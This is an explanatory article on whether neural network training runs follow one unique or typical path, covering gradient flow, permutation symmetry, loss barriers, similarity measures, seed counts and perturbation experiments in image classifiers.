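# Do neural networks reach a solution by one typical path? Uniqueness and typicality of gradient descent trajectories

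## What would it mean for training to follow one path?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. It consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples.

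The loss is a single number for how badly the outputs fit. Because the examples stay the same, the loss depends on the weights alone, and researchers often picture it as a landscape: every setting of the weights is a location, and the loss is its height. Gradient descent is a procedure for walking downhill in this landscape. It computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the weights a small step the opposite way, and repeats:

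θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η ∇L(θ(k))

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through all the examples.

A computer's random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. The seed therefore fixes the random choices in a training run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data, though what it controls varies between experiments. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed set both in the image experiments but only the starting weights in the others.

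A network's trajectory, or path, is the sequence of states it passes through in training. Two runs that differ only in their seed often end with nearly the same loss, but they may have taken different paths.

### One start, one path

From a single exact starting point, gradient descent follows one path almost trivially. As the steps become very small, gradient descent turns into gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). If the gradient changes smoothly enough with the weights θ, exactly one solution passes through each point, by the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, a standard result on differential equations. Paths from different starts can get closer, but they cannot join unless one start lies on the other's path.

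One exception involves the most common activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. Its graph has a kink at zero, where the slope is undefined. *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020) gives an example with one data point and one neuron that starts exactly on the kink. From that start, there is one solution in which the weights never move and another in which the loss falls to zero. *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* (2021) recovers a single solution by allowing only those in which a "degenerate" neuron, one where the smoothness condition can fail, stays degenerate. Software avoids the ambiguity by assigning a fixed slope at the kink.

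SGD adds randomness during training. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes training as one map applied repeatedly to the starting weights, with a noise term that covers batch selection, random data augmentation and hardware nondeterminism. Once the noise is fixed, the final weights depend only on the starting weights.

Fixing the seed does not fully remove variation from hardware. Computers round the results of additions, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which a graphics processor combines them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. The intended random choices still seem to matter more. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator repeatedly and scored its pictures by FID, a measure of how far generated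 images are from real ones. The standard deviation of the score across runs was 0.438 when everything varied, 0.336 when only the random noise added at each training step varied, 0.294 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.221 when only the data order varied. The paper also ran 24 repeats with all of these held fixed and concluded that numerical error did not drive the differences.

The question of whether training follows one path is about runs with different starting weights or different data orders. A different data order is enough to separate the runs' weights. In *Stuck in a What?* (2016), networks with identical starting weights ended far apart when their data was shuffled differently.

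### Three claims

People who say that networks "follow the same path" may mean any of three things.

- **Path uniqueness:** at a stated level of description, only one path leads from the usual starting states to a given solution structure (the way a trained network does its task, whichever neurons do it). A single counterexample refutes this.
- **Path typicality:** nearly all runs drawn at random take paths close to one another. Other paths may exist, provided that random starts almost never lead to them.
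- **Robustness:** a run that something pushes off its path returns to it.

Uniqueness implies typicality, but not the reverse. Robustness is separate from both. If a loss landscape had two deep valleys and half of all runs went into each, every run might recover from a push, yet no path would be typical. Conversely, runs might stay close together only because they started close together, and a run that strayed would not return. Robustness also bears on a debate among AI alignment researchers about path dependence, which is how sensitive the final model is to the details of its training.

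### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, with no nonlinearity. If the weights are a and b, the network turns an input x into abx. To reproduce its input, the network needs ab = 1, so we can use the loss (ab − 1)²/2. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the learning dynamics of this network as part of a theory of much larger linear networks.

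The slope of the loss is (ab − 1)b in the direction of a and (ab − 1)a in the direction of b. Gradient flow moves against the slope:

da/dt = b(1 − ab)
db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The behaviour is easier to follow in the sum u = a + b and the difference v = a − b. Adding the two equations gives the first line below, and subtracting them gives the second:

du/dt = u(1 − ab)
dv/dt = −v(1 − ab)

As long as ab is below 1, u grows in size and v shrinks at the same proportional rate. Their product uv = a² − b² therefore stays constant, and each run moves along a hyperbola until it meets the curve ab = 1. The sign of u also stays the same, so a run ends on the branch of the solution curve where both weights are positive if a + b starts above zero, and on the branch where both are negative if it starts below zero.

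Run A starts at (0.01, 0.02) and run B at (0.01, −0.02), so their starting points differ only in the sign of one small weight.

| Time | Run A: (a, b) | Run A: ab | Run B: (a, b) | Run B: ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.010, 0.020) | 0.0002 | (0.010, −0.020) | −0.0002 |
| 2 | (0.109, 0.111) | 0.012 | (−0.035, −0.039) | 0.001 |
| 4 | (0.634, 0.634) | 0.40 | (−0.263, −0.264) | 0.07 |
| 6 | (0.987, 0.987) | 0.97 | (−0.896, −0.896) | 0.80 |
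| 8 | (1.000, 1.000) | 1.00 | (−0.998, −0.998) | 1.00 |

The weights (a, b) end near (1, 1) in run A and near (−1, −1) in run B. But the network's output depends on the weights only through their product ab, which rises along the same S-shaped curve in both runs, though later in run B.

The delay follows from the equations. Near the start ab is almost zero, so u grows like e^t. Run A begins with u = 0.03 and run B with u = −0.01, so run B takes a time of about ln 3 ≈ 1.1 to triple its u to −0.03. Since uv stays at −0.0003, v must then be 0.01, which puts run B at (a, b) = (−0.01, −0.02), run A's starting point with both signs reversed. From then on, run B mirrors run A exactly, and ab takes the same values because reversing both signs leaves it unchanged.

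Comparing two runs at equal times can show a large difference in function even when both runs trace the same curve. Run A's product reaches 0.5 at about time 4.2, when run B's is still near 0.1, but run B follows the same curve 1.1 time units later.

The answer to each of the three claims depends here on what one tracks. If the starting weights are small and random, with either sign equally likely, half the runs go to each branch, so no path through the weights is typical, but the rise of the product ab is typical, up to a delay. The exception is a run that starts on the line a = −b, where the sum u stays at zero and the run converges to the origin, with ab = 0. The origin is a saddle, a point where the gradient vanishes but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A random start lands exactly on this line with probability zero. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016)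 proves more generally that, for smooth losses whose saddles all have a direction of strictly downward curvature, gradient descent with small constant steps and a random start almost surely avoids ending at a saddle. Such paths therefore matter only for claims about every possible run.

To test robustness, suppose a disturbance moves a finished network from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1). Further training brings the product back to 1, but a² − b² is now 0.21 and stays there, so the network recovers its function while its weights settle near (1.05, 0.95). The effect of a disturbance also depends on when it happens. Subtracting 0.04 from b at the start turns run A into run B, whereas the same change at (1, 1) leaves the run on its own branch. Kwok and colleagues found something similar in real networks, where disturbing a single weight reliably made runs diverge if it happened early in training but not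 if it happened later.

### Weights, predictions, features and the order of skills

Ordinary networks have a symmetry similar to the sign reversal that separates runs A and B, but much larger, called permutation symmetry. Reordering the neurons in a layer and moving their connections with them leaves the network's function exactly the same. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! orderings, a number with 158 digits, and each gives a different point in weight space.

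Gradient descent preserves this symmetry. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) has a simple illustration with the loss w₁² + w₂². At the point (1, 2) the gradient is (2, 4), and at the swapped point (2, 1) it is (4, 2), so a step from the swapped point is the swapped step. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, prove by induction over the steps that a run from reordered starting weights follows the reordered path throughout, provided the batches are the same. They also show that when the starting weights within each layer are independent draws from one distribution, training is equally likely to arrive at any reordered copy of a network. (There are exceptions, for instance if the training recipe always switches off the same particular neurons.)

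This rules out a unique path in the raw weights for almost any network with a hidden layer. It also rules out a typical one, since no copy is favoured over the rest. Starting all the neurons with the same weights would not help. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that identical neurons would all perform the same computation, so the layer would behave as if it had only one. Experiments are needed to tell whether runs match after their neurons are relabelled.

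Training runs can follow similar paths in their predictions even when their weights follow different ones. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, trained an image classifier from three random starts on 5,000 images and recorded its weights and outputs after each epoch. The weights began far apart and moved further apart, while the outputs began at nearly the same place, followed almost the same path early in training, and separated later. Three runs in a two-dimensional plot are weak evidence, but *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) reports very similar paths across many architectures and training methods in prediction space, the space of the probabilities a network gives on a fixed set of inputs.

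Networks that make the same predictions can still have different features, the internal responses of their hidden neurons. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-neuron networks on exclusive-or, where the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Random starts led to six distinct solutions in two families, and the pattern of similarities among internal responses in one family was nearly uncorrelated with that in the other. They also built larger networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated internal patterns. These constructions show that such pairs are possible, but not how often training produces them.

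One can also ignore a network's internals and record only the order in which it learns skills. Saxe and colleagues showed that a linear network with many independent relationships to learn will learn the stronger ones faster. Two runs could therefore learn in the same order while using different neurons for every part of the task.

### A shared endpoint is not a shared path

The two-weight network also shows that the endpoint doesn't determine the path. A run that starts at about (2, 2.000075) lies on the same hyperbola as run A and ends at exactly the same point, but the two runs have no earlier point in common. The product of the weights falls from 4 to 1 in this run, while in run A it rises to 1 from almost zero.

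Training is less tidy in larger networks. Breuel (2015), in *On the Convergence of SGD Training of Neural Networks*, trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and followed their outputs on 1,000 test images. The networks appeared to head towards a common optimum, but along separate paths that still reflected their starting weights. The paths of two networks had not met after 500 epochs. This is nearly the reverse of what Benjamin and colleagues saw. A plausible reason is that Breuel's networks classified almost all the test images correctly, so their outputs had to agree, whereas Benjamin and colleagues' picture classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy on new images, so their outputs could differ much more.

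Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Characterize The Landscape of Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks*, observed both situations. They attached the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, retrained only the layer at the joint, and measured how much accuracy the hybrid lost. When they drew the starting weights of two image classifiers by the same method, the hybrids worked well at every stage of training, even though the weights stayed far apart after alignment. When they used different methods, the hybrids failed badly at first and worked well later, so the features reached a common endpoint by different paths. Gu and colleagues call the path "unique", but their experiments support a claim closer to typicality among networks whose starting weights are drawn by the same method. The main demonstration uses a single pair of runs.

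## How can two training runs be compared?

Breuel, Benjamin and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues all asked whether training runs follow similar paths, but their answers are hard to compare because they measured different things. Researchers usually save copies of a network during training (checkpoints) and compare one run's checkpoints with another's. The result depends on the measure, which checkpoints they pair up, and how much similarity they would expect anyway.

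### Distance between weights

The simplest measure treats each network's weights as a point and takes the straight-line distance between the points:

‖θ − θ′‖ = √( Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)² )

In the two-weight network, run A ends at (1, 1) and run B at (−1, −1). The distance between these endpoints is √8 ≈ 2.83, although both networks compute the same function.

The size of the distance also doesn't show how much it matters. Kwok and colleagues took pairs of almost identical image classifiers and trained them further on a new set of images. Some pairs ended about 40 units apart, yet the loss did not measurably rise anywhere on the straight line between them. In *Stuck in a What?*, all pairs of solutions lay roughly equally far apart, but unrelated networks would too, because two independent random vectors in a space with very many dimensions are almost perpendicular. If both have length r, the distance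 between them is close to r√2.

### The loss barrier

Another approach is to mix the weights of two networks in gradually changing proportions and record the loss of each mixture. The loss barrier is the largest rise above the loss that one would get by interpolating between the two endpoints:

B(θ, θ′) = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1−α)L(θ′) ]

Halfway between the endpoints of runs A and B, both weights are zero. The network then outputs zero for every input, and its loss is (0 − 1)²/2 = 0.5. Both endpoints have zero loss, and no other mixture has a higher loss than the midpoint, so the barrier is 0.5.

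*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) defines the barrier slightly differently. It uses the percentage of wrong answers instead of the loss and subtracts the plain average of the two endpoints. The paper tests 30 evenly spaced mixtures and counts a rise of less than 2% as no barrier. Subtracting the average gives the same result as the formula above when the endpoints are equally good. But if the endpoints had losses of 0 and 1 and the loss changed evenly between them, the formula would give 0, while subtracting the average would give 0.5. The formula fits the idea of a single bowl-shaped valley better, because a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its values.

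Two networks separated by a high barrier may still lie in the same valley. Frankle and colleagues cite earlier work that connected independently trained image classifiers by curved paths of constant loss. Networks with zero barrier between them can still disagree on individual examples, so a zero barrier doesn't prove that they are the same.

A barrier can also be large between networks that compute exactly the same function. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have the product 1, but their midpoint (5.5, 0.55) has the product 3.025 and a loss of about 2.05. Replacing the second network with (100, 0.01) raises the barrier to about 300. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that rescaling can make the barrier arbitrarily large in a broad class of multi-layer networks. In the two-weight network, gradient flow from small starting weights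 would not reach solutions with such unequal weights, because it keeps a² − b² constant. Even so, a barrier alone is weak evidence that two networks compute different functions.

### Matching neurons

Reordering the neurons can also create a barrier. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the responses of two ReLU neurons. One has an input weight of 1 and responds to positive inputs, and the other has an input weight of −1 and responds to negative inputs. If a copy has these neurons in the opposite order, the network halfway between the original and the copy has input weights of zero, so it outputs zero for every x. Swapping the neurons back removes the barrier.

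For real networks, researchers search for the permutation π that brings π(θ′) closest to θ and then measure the barrier between θ and π(θ′). *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) describes the common version, weight matching, which minimises the distance between the weights. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) instead uses the permutation that makes the neurons' responses most similar.

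A large layer has too many orderings to try them all, and the matching algorithms may miss the best one. Kwok and colleagues therefore treat the barrier after matching as an upper bound. A low barrier shows that the networks are connected once their neurons are relabelled, but a high one may mean either that the networks really differ or that the search failed. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* takes the barriers that remained in narrow networks as a sign that the solutions are "genuinely different", but a failed search can't establish that. Permutations also leave out other symmetries. Runs A and B have only one hidden neuron, so no reordering can align them, but reversing both signs does.

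Matching networks in pairs is also weaker than matching them all at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and Denton, 2024) distinguishes between finding a separate permutation for every pair and finding one permutation per network that works with all the others. If networks B and C each match A after relabelling, there may still be a barrier between B and C. The claim that many runs share one path through the weights, up to relabelling, requires the stronger kind of match.

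### Features and predictions

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares features without matching neurons. Both networks receive the same set of images, and we subtract each neuron's average response. For every pair of images, we then multiply each neuron's two responses and add up the products over the layer. This gives a table K of how similarly the first network responds to any two images, and a table K′ for the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables:

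CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

Here ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. A value of 1 means the tables are identical up to scale, and 0 means they have nothing in common. If each layer had only one neuron, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two neurons' responses. Kwok and colleagues report the angle itself, which runs from 0 for identical features to π/2.

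Reordering the neurons does not change the centered kernel alignment (CKA) score, because CKA sums over neurons and the order of a sum does not matter. For the same reason, CKA cannot show which neuron does what or how later layers use the features. Strong responses dominate the sums, so a weak but important feature barely affects the score.

The Bhattacharyya distance, which *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* uses, compares predictions. If two networks assign the probabilities pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) to label c on the n-th of N images, the distance is:

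d(P, Q) = −(1/N) Σₙ ln Σ_c √( pₙ(c) qₙ(c) )

Suppose one image has two possible labels, cat and dog. Network P gives the labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, network Q gives 0.6 and 0.4, and network R gives 0.1 and 0.9.

- **P and Q:** √(0.9 × 0.6) + √(0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.935, and −ln 0.935 ≈ 0.067.
- **P and R:** √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6, and −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51.

The distance between identical predictions is zero. If the image shows a cat, the distance from P to the correct answer (1 for cat, 0 for dog) is −ln √0.9 ≈ 0.053. This is half of P's cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

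The average over images doesn't show whether two networks disagree slightly on many images or strongly on a few. It also depends on which images are used, because networks that fit their training images well must make similar predictions on them. New images are a harder test. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, well-trained networks ended within 0.02 of the correct labels on the training images, but up to 0.58 away on test images.

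### Equal steps or equal progress

A difference in speed distorts a comparison at equal steps, just as run B's delay did. If we repeat run A at twice the speed, the product ab at time 2 is 0.40, compared with 0.012 in the original, although both runs pass through the same states.

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* replaces the step count with a measure of progress. It marks two points in prediction space: "ignorance", where every label has the same probability, and "truth", where the correct labels have probability 1. It then draws the shortest path between them and finds the point on that path nearest to the network. The position of that point, from 0 to 1, is the network's progress s. The distance between two runs u and v is the average Bhattacharyya distance at equal progress:

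d(u, v) = ∫₀¹ d(P_u(s), P_v(s)) ds

This clock can overstate how far a network has trained. In a task with ten labels, a network that is completely confident and wrong about two-thirds of the images would still have a progress of 1. Such cases were rare on the training images, where progress tracked the error rate closely (R² = 0.95), and the paper suggests that the error rate would have worked almost as well.

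Comparing two runs at equal progress hides differences in timing, such as a long pause in one run. A large residual network (a common type of image classifier) followed nearly the same route as a small one but got further with the same number of updates, and a comparison at equal progress removes that difference. Anyone who wants to know when a network acquires a skill also needs the original step counts.

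Alignment can make agreement trivial. If we track only one number, such as ab, and it rises steadily from 0 to 1 in both runs, the two curves always coincide when we compare them at equal values of ab. Agreement is informative only if it extends to quantities that the alignment does not fix, such as which images the two networks classify correctly at a given overall error rate.

### How much similarity would chance produce?

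Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to draw a path through a space with millions of dimensions. It finds the direction in which the points recorded along the path vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. *Stuck in a What?* applied PCA to one training run of a network with 819,557 weights. The first two components accounted for 81.39% of the variance and the first ten for 95.63%, which suggests that training follows a simple, smooth route.

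Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what a random walk would give. Each step of the walk is independent of the earlier ones and has no preferred direction. They proved that for a long walk, in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, component k accounts for this share of the variance:

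6 / (π²k²)

The formula gives 61% for the first component, 76% for the first two and 94% for the first ten, close to the figures for the real network. The plotted walk is also smooth. Its position along component k follows a cosine wave with k half-cycles. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. The curves are smooth because each position is the sum of all the steps so far, so neighbouring positions share almost all their steps and slow swings dominate the variance.

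Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also recorded the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. Its PCA plots from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component accounted for more of the variance, as it would if the weights also drifted steadily in one direction. A random walk also produces a smooth low-dimensional curve, so the drift, not the curve, is evidence that training is more than a random walk.

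Plotting runs separately can also make them look more alike than they are. Two independent random walks, each plotted in its own principal components, trace nearly the same parabola even though they move in unrelated directions. All the runs therefore have to go into one joint analysis. When *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* did this for weights from different random starts, a few components were no longer enough, and the share of variance they explained fell in proportion to the number of starts.

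Other measures need their own baselines. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found that averaging the weights of networks worked steadily better as the networks got wider, until the average performed as well as the originals without any permutation. A low barrier between wide networks after permuting them therefore needs to be compared with the barrier before.

Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) give a good example of such controls in *BUMP*. They matched pairs of very wide image classifiers and moved each network a tenth of the way towards its partner. Accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. This gain does not show up in the barrier, which measures only the worst mixture. The gain disappeared when they moved the networks the same distance towards a random point, or towards a copy of the partner in which they had reversed a random half of the weight differences. The effect therefore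 depends on the partner's trained weights, not just on the distance moved.

Sometimes the best baseline is another group of runs. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, networks that differed only in their starting weights typically lay about 0.05 from their group's average predictions at equal progress. For a single image with two possible labels, 0.05 is the distance between giving "cat" a probability of 90% and giving it 65%. Two different training set-ups were about 0.15 apart, so the starting weights seem to matter less than the set-up. The comparison slightly favours that conclusion, because two runs can be further from each other than either is from their average.

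### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose that a fraction p of all runs takes some other route. The chance that a single run does not take it is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with seeing no such run at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.741, so p ≈ 26%.

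| Runs, all on one route | Other routes could still have a frequency of up to |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so ruling out a route that one run in a thousand takes would require about 3,000 runs. If one of ten runs takes another route, the upper bound on that route's frequency rises from 26% to 39%.

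Many experiments in this field use few seeds. The main demonstration by Gu and colleagues uses a single pair of runs, which corresponds to the first row of the table. Frankle and colleagues averaged over nine combinations, but these paired three starting networks with three data orders each, so they include only three independent draws of the starting weights. Comparing every pair of runs does not add independent draws either, since the 45 pairs formed by ten runs still come from only ten draws.

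The bound never reaches zero, so repeated runs can support path typicality but can't prove path uniqueness. It applies only to runs drawn the same way, with the same architecture, data and method of choosing the starting weights. It also covers only differences between routes that the chosen measure detects. If a hundred runs are compared only by their predictions and all match, the bound doesn't limit how often their features differ.

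## Do different runs take the same path through the weights?

Training is equally likely to produce any ordering of the neurons within a layer, so runs from independent starting weights cannot share a typical path through the raw weights. They could still share a path once their neurons are reordered to match, and runs that start from identical weights could share one without any reordering. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on image classifiers.

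### Straight lines from start to finish

*Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) measured the loss along the straight line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights. In most of the seven kinds of model tested, the loss fell smoothly all the way, which made training look simple, and the exceptions were mild. In one image network, the line crossed a low, wide barrier near the start. In a generative model (one that learns to produce data like its examples), it crossed a poor local minimum that SGD had passed at a distance.

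Much of SGD's movement is along the straight line, but its path deviates from the line. In one handwritten-digit classifier, the position along the line accounted for at least two-thirds of the length of the weight vector throughout training.

The loss can fall smoothly along the straight line from a run's start to its end even when other runs reach different solutions. In the two-weight network, this is true of both run A and run B, yet a barrier of 0.5 separates their ends. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same thing in a real network, where two seeds led to solutions with a barrier between them. They attributed the barrier to the runs leaving the saddle at the origin in different ways, not to a difference in the quality of the solutions.

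A shared start doesn't keep runs together either. In *Stuck in a What?*, copies of a digit classifier moved apart when they were trained on the same data in different orders. This happened even when the network was copied only after ten epochs of training, when it misclassified only about 1% of its training images. The paper concludes that the copies headed for different minima, but it measured only distances. The networks fitted their training data perfectly by epoch 100 and kept moving for another hundred epochs, so they may instead have drifted apart across one flat region.

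Noise alone can keep two copies of a network apart. In *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*, Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example with two possible training steps. One sends the weights to a point x and the other to a point y, wherever the weights were before. If the steps come in random order, the weights jump between x and y forever, and two copies trained with different orders will often have different weights. They also cite several proofs that SGD with a constant learning rate generally settles into a probability distribution over weights, not at a single point.

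### Copies that split early and copies that split late

Error barriers are a better test than distances. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They then measured the error barrier between the two results, which is how much the error rises along the straight line between their weights. If there was no barrier, they counted the copies as lying in the same low-loss basin.

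When the copies split at the very start, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except LeNet, a small digit classifier. When they split later, this barrier shrank and eventually disappeared. The table shows how much training each network needed before the split for its copies to end in the same basin, judged by test error. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger set with 1,000 classes.

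| Network | Images | Training needed before the split |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 epochs (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs (20%) |

Whether two copies appear to share a basin depends on the images used to measure the barrier. On training images, the barrier for ResNet-50 disappeared only when the copies split later, and the barrier for Inception-v3 remained at every split Frankle and colleagues tried. The LeNet result makes it more plausible that the copies in *Stuck in a What?* stayed in one basin, since they classified the same kind of digits as LeNet.

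Copies that split later have less time to separate, which could have produced the whole effect. To check, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning rate schedule and gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after every split. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the effect came from the state of the network at the split rather than the remaining training time.

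Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, used the same method and found that two to three epochs were enough to determine the final basin. They describe a short chaotic phase at the start of training, followed by a stable one. Their main results come from ResNet-20, but they report similar results for a wider residual network and a simple convolutional network.

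In all but the smallest of these networks, two runs from the same starting weights usually end in different basins, because the data order affects the outcome early in training. The run becomes robust to the data order later, but well before it has finished learning.

### One changed weight

After a split, the copies receive different data at every step. They might separate because this noise keeps pushing them apart, or because training amplifies any small difference. Kwok and colleagues distinguished these explanations by giving the copies the same noise.

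They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step, copied it and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then finished training with the same batches, the same changes to the images and deterministic arithmetic. Without the initial change, the copies ended up identical, so any difference at the end came from that change.

Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of perturbation. One was an extra gradient step on a randomly chosen batch, which moves the weights in a direction that training might take. The other was random noise distributed like the starting weights. They set the size of each perturbation as a percentage of the size of the starting weights taken together. They repeated each setting with three seeds.

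At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% produced a large barrier between the finished networks, and changing a single weight was enough to produce one. This change was well below the noise from hardware nondeterminism, so rounding differences between two runs of the same program could plausibly also send them to different basins.

The sensitivity fell quickly. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training (step 125 of 25,000, less than a third of the first epoch). Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% still produced a barrier.

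At the start of training, both kinds of perturbation led to high barriers, which suggests that the state of the network mattered more than the direction of the perturbation. Later in training, the network tolerated random noise better than an extra gradient step.

The point at which a network becomes stable therefore depends on the disturbance. Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 became stable to different data at every later step only after 3% of training, but this is a much harder test than one small push. Kwok and colleagues ran both tests on the same kind of network, scaling the push to the noise of a single SGD step, and found lower barriers with the push.

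Some training choices made the network less sensitive:

- **Warm-up:** The learning rate normally rose from a low value during the first 2% of training. Extending this period to 20% increased stability.
- **Width:** A ResNet-8, which has fewer but wider layers and a similar number of weights, was the most stable of the networks they compared.
- **Optimizer:** Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, made training less stable than SGD.

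Combining the wider network with the longer warm-up helped more than either change alone, but barriers remained after perturbations at the start. The paper's main text reports that larger batches increase stability and that weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) reduces it, but an appendix reports the opposite for both.

Pretraining had a stronger effect. A ResNet-50 pretrained for a long time on a related image set showed almost no barrier after perturbations of up to 1%, even at the start of fine-tuning. The pattern was less regular in language models.

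The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where small differences grow exponentially. There is a simple reason to expect this in gradient descent. If two copies differ by a small amount δ in a direction where the loss has curvature h, one step with learning rate η changes the difference to approximately:

δ(k+1) ≈ (1 − ηh) δ(k)

Where the loss curves downwards, h is negative and the difference grows. For η = 0.1 and h = −1, each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, so after 100 steps it is almost 14,000 times as large. The final difference should also be proportional to the initial one.

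Neither prediction held over the course of training. The distance and the barrier between the copies did not grow exponentially, and their curves were nearly the same for every size of perturbation. The two-weight network shows how the size of a perturbation can become irrelevant. Any small perturbation that reverses the sign of a + b sends the run to the other branch, and the two runs then end about 2.83 apart, whatever its size. But the early growth in that network is exponential, so this example doesn't explain the curves that Kwok and colleagues measured, and they leave the mechanism open.

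### Do the runs differ only in the order of their neurons?

A small push might merely lead some neurons to swap roles, in which case the barrier between the finished copies would have little meaning.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that relabelling explains all the barriers between sufficiently wide networks. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) states the conjecture formally: with high probability, a solution found by SGD belongs to a set in which suitable permutations almost remove the barrier between any two members. If this is right, wide networks typically end in one basin up to relabelling, although they could still reach it by different routes.

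Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tested the idea on pairs of independently trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. They matched the neurons of each pair and varied the width. Barriers remained at the standard width, but they fell as the networks got wider, eventually to zero.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that matching lowered the barriers enough only when VGG-16 was 4 times its usual width and ResNet-20 was 32 times. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the wide ResNet-20 has about 280 million weights instead of 274,000. Width alone may explain some of the drop in the barriers, because averaging very wide networks works even without matching.

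Other matching methods have not removed the loss barrier between narrower networks. In *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) describe a method that left a low but nonzero barrier between two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and a substantial one between VGG networks. They consider the weaker conjecture that straight lines of low loss connect every solution to one central solution, but not necessarily to every other solution.

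Kwok and colleagues applied Ainsworth and colleagues' matching algorithm to the pairs of perturbed copies after training, and the barriers stayed as high as before. The algorithm tended to move more neurons in pairs with higher barriers, but undoing these apparent swaps did not bring the networks into one basin. Kwok and colleagues argue that the copies had learned different functions. They point out that matching usually lowers the barrier between independently started networks at least somewhat, so it should have lowered these barriers too if permutations were the main cause.

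The network was narrow by the standards of *Git Re-Basin*, which weakens this argument. It had about a million weights, four times as many as the standard ResNet-20. That made it about twice the standard width, far from the 32 times at which matching works for independently started networks. The experiment shows that known matching methods fail in a network of ordinary size, even when both copies had the same starting weights, but it doesn't contradict the conjecture about wide networks.

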